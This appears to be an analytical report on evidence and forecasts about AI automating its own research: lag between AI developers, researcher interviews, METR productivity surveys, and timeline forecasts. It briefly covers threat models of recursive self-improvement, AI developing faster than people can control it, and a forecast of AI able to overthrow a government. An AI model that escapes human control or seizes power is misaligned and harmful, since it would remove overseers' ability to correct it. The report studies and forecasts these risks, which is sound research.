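Comparisons of public models understate a leader's lead if the leader holds its models back for longer than followers do. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind Fable 5. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days before Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about 280 days behind, minus the time Amazon had used Ergo internally before releasing it.

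A lead measured in months also responds slowly when the leader speeds up. In the invented example below, the leader and its follower each gain one point a month, and the follower is four months behind. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 |
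| 12 | 16 | 8 |

For the first four months, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed at the old pace, so the lag in months does not change. The gap in points starts widening immediately, but only a test with a fixed scale would show it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* warns that the public may not notice an early acceleration, because AI already improves faster than most people can follow.

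The example gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's lead has grown so far. METR found that the company's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. If followers had kept their old pace, their lag would have reached about eight months by late 2026, but Raschka measured two to three. Followers have probably sped up too, perhaps by using AI in their own research, copying the leaders or buying more compute. Tuning for public benchmarks could also hide part of a growing gap.

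Data on public models cannot yet show whether there has been a more recent acceleration. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in its log-perplexity mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own uplift doubled in the few months before October. If AI began to widen the leaders' advantage only in August 2026, a follower four months behind would not reach the August level until December, so the lag in months could not start to grow before then.

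## Surveys, interviews and forecasts

Researchers at AI developers may notice an acceleration before it appears in data on public models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

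The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven of them had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. Many had therefore already thought about the subject, and the percentages below don't describe AI researchers in general.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, while only six raised the concentration of power.

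The study defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in capability, driven by AI that develops better AI, eventually without people. It gave no overall count of participants who thought automated research could cause one. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 cited technical limits, such as scarce compute or data, as reasons to doubt explosive growth. Most participants seem to have considered an explosion possible without being confident it would happen.

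Staff at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Some of the developers' staff said they had seen earlier doubts about AI progress proved wrong. Sceptics said the companies exaggerate to please investors. Academics have incentives too, and one PhD student said that colleagues might think anyone who raised the subject was a crackpot.

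Inside knowledge may explain part of this difference, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier developer. Interviewing the same researchers before and after they joined would help separate the two explanations.

### Would developers keep the best models to themselves?

According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 10 expected developers to keep them internal, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or government. The figure of 17 may include people who expected a mixture, such as selling a weaker version and keeping the full model internal.

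Twelve participants mentioned developers' wish to avoid helping competitors, and ten mentioned scarce compute. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would take $1 million in salaries. Ten pointed out that developers need revenue and investment, which would push them to release their models.

Events so far fit both predictions. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could buy a similar model. The Indian Express reports that METR later found three more unreleased models at Anthropic, which finished training between July and October 2026. When METR's investigation ended in late October, the oldest had been finished for three to four months, about as long as the earlier delay. This is not yet evidence that Anthropic is holding models back for longer.

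### Which milestones have passed

The interviewers also asked what would change participants' minds. The table compares some of their answers with the evidence available by December 2026.

| Milestone named in 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Passed for software work that is easy to check |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code | Probably passed where tests can check the code |
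| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Agents have trained a language model from scratch, but with too little compute for a good model of that size |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain, which METR considers very weak evidence |
| Developers use very advanced models only internally | Passed, but so far only for months at a time |
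| AI invents a new way to refine models after initial training and shows that it works at 30 billion parameters | Not clearly passed; one method from Anthropic's agents brought no clear gain on a production model |

Whether AI has reached the 40-hour milestone depends on the kind of task. Clark's *Automating AI Research* cites METR's estimates that the length of task AI completes half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long when the work is software whose results are easy to check. For Opus 4.6, that would be about 240 hours.

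Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. That has been a good prediction so far, since the milestones that AI has passed mostly concern coding, and the one that requires a new training method has not been met. The PhD student who proposed that milestone expected AI to improve training efficiency substantially within one or two years, and that period has not ended.

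### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about what they gained from AI. The survey, published in May, asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers). The median gain in speed was 3x, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

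Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a small website that is only slightly useful.

METR suspects that Anthropic's staff think mainly of speed when they estimate their own uplift. If the ratio between gains in value and gains in speed was the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, the fourfold estimate from March would correspond to a gain in value by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. This correction may be too large, because Anthropic asked staff to count only projects they would have worked on anyway.

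Even the lower figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's staff, who knew that programmers in its randomised trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It recommends that AI companies also survey managers, who may judge the value of staff's work more accurately.

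### Why the same evidence fits opposing views

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place at about the same time as the 25 interviews and found a similar split. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held it in July 2025 and published the report in January 2026. Participants had four different pictures of what would happen as AI took over more research:

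- AI removes each bottleneck soon after it appears, and research becomes ten times, then a hundred times, then a thousand times as productive.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries improve AI too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
- AI automates some activities, such as coding, while those it cannot do limit the overall pace.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain essential even if progress is very fast.

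Early evidence can fit all four. In 2025, for example, frontier models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected a plateau could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected rapid progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. An optimist can argue that each newly automated task speeds up automation of the rest. A sceptic can reply that AI does the easily checked tasks first, so progress will slow when those run out. Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026 is consistent with both arguments.

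Participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other work almost automatically or only after slow data collection and physical trials. If the transfer were slow, governments might have time to respond after research became highly automated but before the largest effects reached the rest of society.

A forecasting study suggests that one kind of evidence could bring the two sides closer. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed. They measured progress by effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both would raise it fourfold. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it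 had in the six years from the start of 2018.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had surpassed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. AI success on day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

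With so few participants, one or two people could change a median noticeably. But the result is a good reason to test AI on month-long projects, which are also closer to real research than most benchmarks. Even if the experts and superforecasters agreed about the pace of progress, they would still disagree about its consequences. When they assumed that progress had tripled in speed, the experts still thought extreme effects on society far more likely than the superforecasters did.

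### Comparing the forecasts

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He relied mainly on public benchmarks, such as a test of real software problems on which the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.

Clark argues that AI advances mostly through ordinary engineering, in which developers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI could therefore automate most of this work without having radical ideas. But his evidence is weaker for tasks closer to AI development. In a test of refining small models after their initial training, the best AI agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human teams. Clark also acknowledges that it is unclear how much AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate.

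In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about how AI will progress. Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better AI would use a fixed stock of compute well enough to produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, AI would be more capable than any human expert.

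In the same month, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published new forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more alarming forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

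| Forecaster and date | Outcome | Estimate | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experts, August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% | Individual judgement |
| METR's superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% | Individual judgement |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its successor without people, by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | Benchmark trends |
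| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 | 35–65% | Simulation, simple trends and judgement |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, within a year | About 33% | Judgement, with a detailed scenario |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion from better software on fixed compute, within three years | 10–20% | Judgement about the research loop |
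| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Judgement |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Someone could give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that an explosion would soon follow if it can. The chance of both would be 15%, within Erdil's range. That person would agree with Clark about automation and with Erdil about the strength of the research loop, which scarce compute could weaken.

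### How the AI Futures model sets its dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate its own development in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because there are many more ways for such a development to be late than early.

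The group's newer model simulates the path from AI that helps programmers to AI that does all AI research. To estimate when coding will be automated, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part of a programmer's output that AI adds. If uplift were now 3, AI would be adding 2, and if that added part doubled every six months, uplift would reach 5 after six months, 9 after a year and 17 after a year and a half.

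The date when uplift reaches 17 depends much more on the doubling time than on today's uplift. If uplift is now 2 rather than 3, it would reach 17 only six months later. But if the added part (uplift minus 1) doubles every year rather than every six months, going from 3 to 17 would take twice as long. METR's survey illustrates how uncertain the trend is. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the added part more than tripled in a year. If it tripled again, the multiplier would be about 4 in March 2027, but respondents forecast only 2.5.

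The model also calculates how much AI speeds up overall progress at a leading developer, and this factor drove the November update. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded from these estimates that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. They then kept only the simulated futures in which the factor was that high in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027.

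They also used simpler methods. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's records of how much research AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff's estimates of their own uplift gives mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but most rely on evidence from Anthropic, so they are far from independent.

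The factor of 1.7 is also very uncertain. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May 2026 in one version of their forecast, so if the low estimate is right, AI's contribution might not have grown since then.

### The forecasters' record

Better models of the research process have moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts as much as new evidence has. In the group's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 when he extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete. A month later, a revised version of the same method gave 2029. In December 2025, the group's median for fully automated coding was three to five years later than it had been in April. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to a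 change in how the group modelled the automation of AI research.

The dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The model was probably overconfident if the new estimate is right, and the November dates are probably too early if it is wrong.

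Other forecasters made similar mistakes in 2026. Redwood Research had expected the tasks AI could handle to be about four times as long on easily checked software work as on METR's tests, but they were 20 times as long. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, but also thinks that some people have since overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 slightly below 50%.

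Kokotajlo does have one notable success, a scenario he wrote in 2021 of the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a basically reasonable, if somewhat garbled, history of those years, but that essay's author co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. Describing the general direction of progress is also easier than predicting the year in which AI will automate a particular job.

Financial interests do not explain the disagreements well. Clark's company sold shares to the public six months after his forecast, but Erdil also works for a frontier developer and expects full automation much later. Kokotajlo has left OpenAI and wants developers to pause, although his group's reputation is tied to an early date. Clark's forecast is easier to check than most because it relies on public benchmarks. The November update is harder to check because it depends heavily on how METR interpreted evidence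 that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

Some predictions will soon be testable. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under its own definition. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil expects AI by then to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
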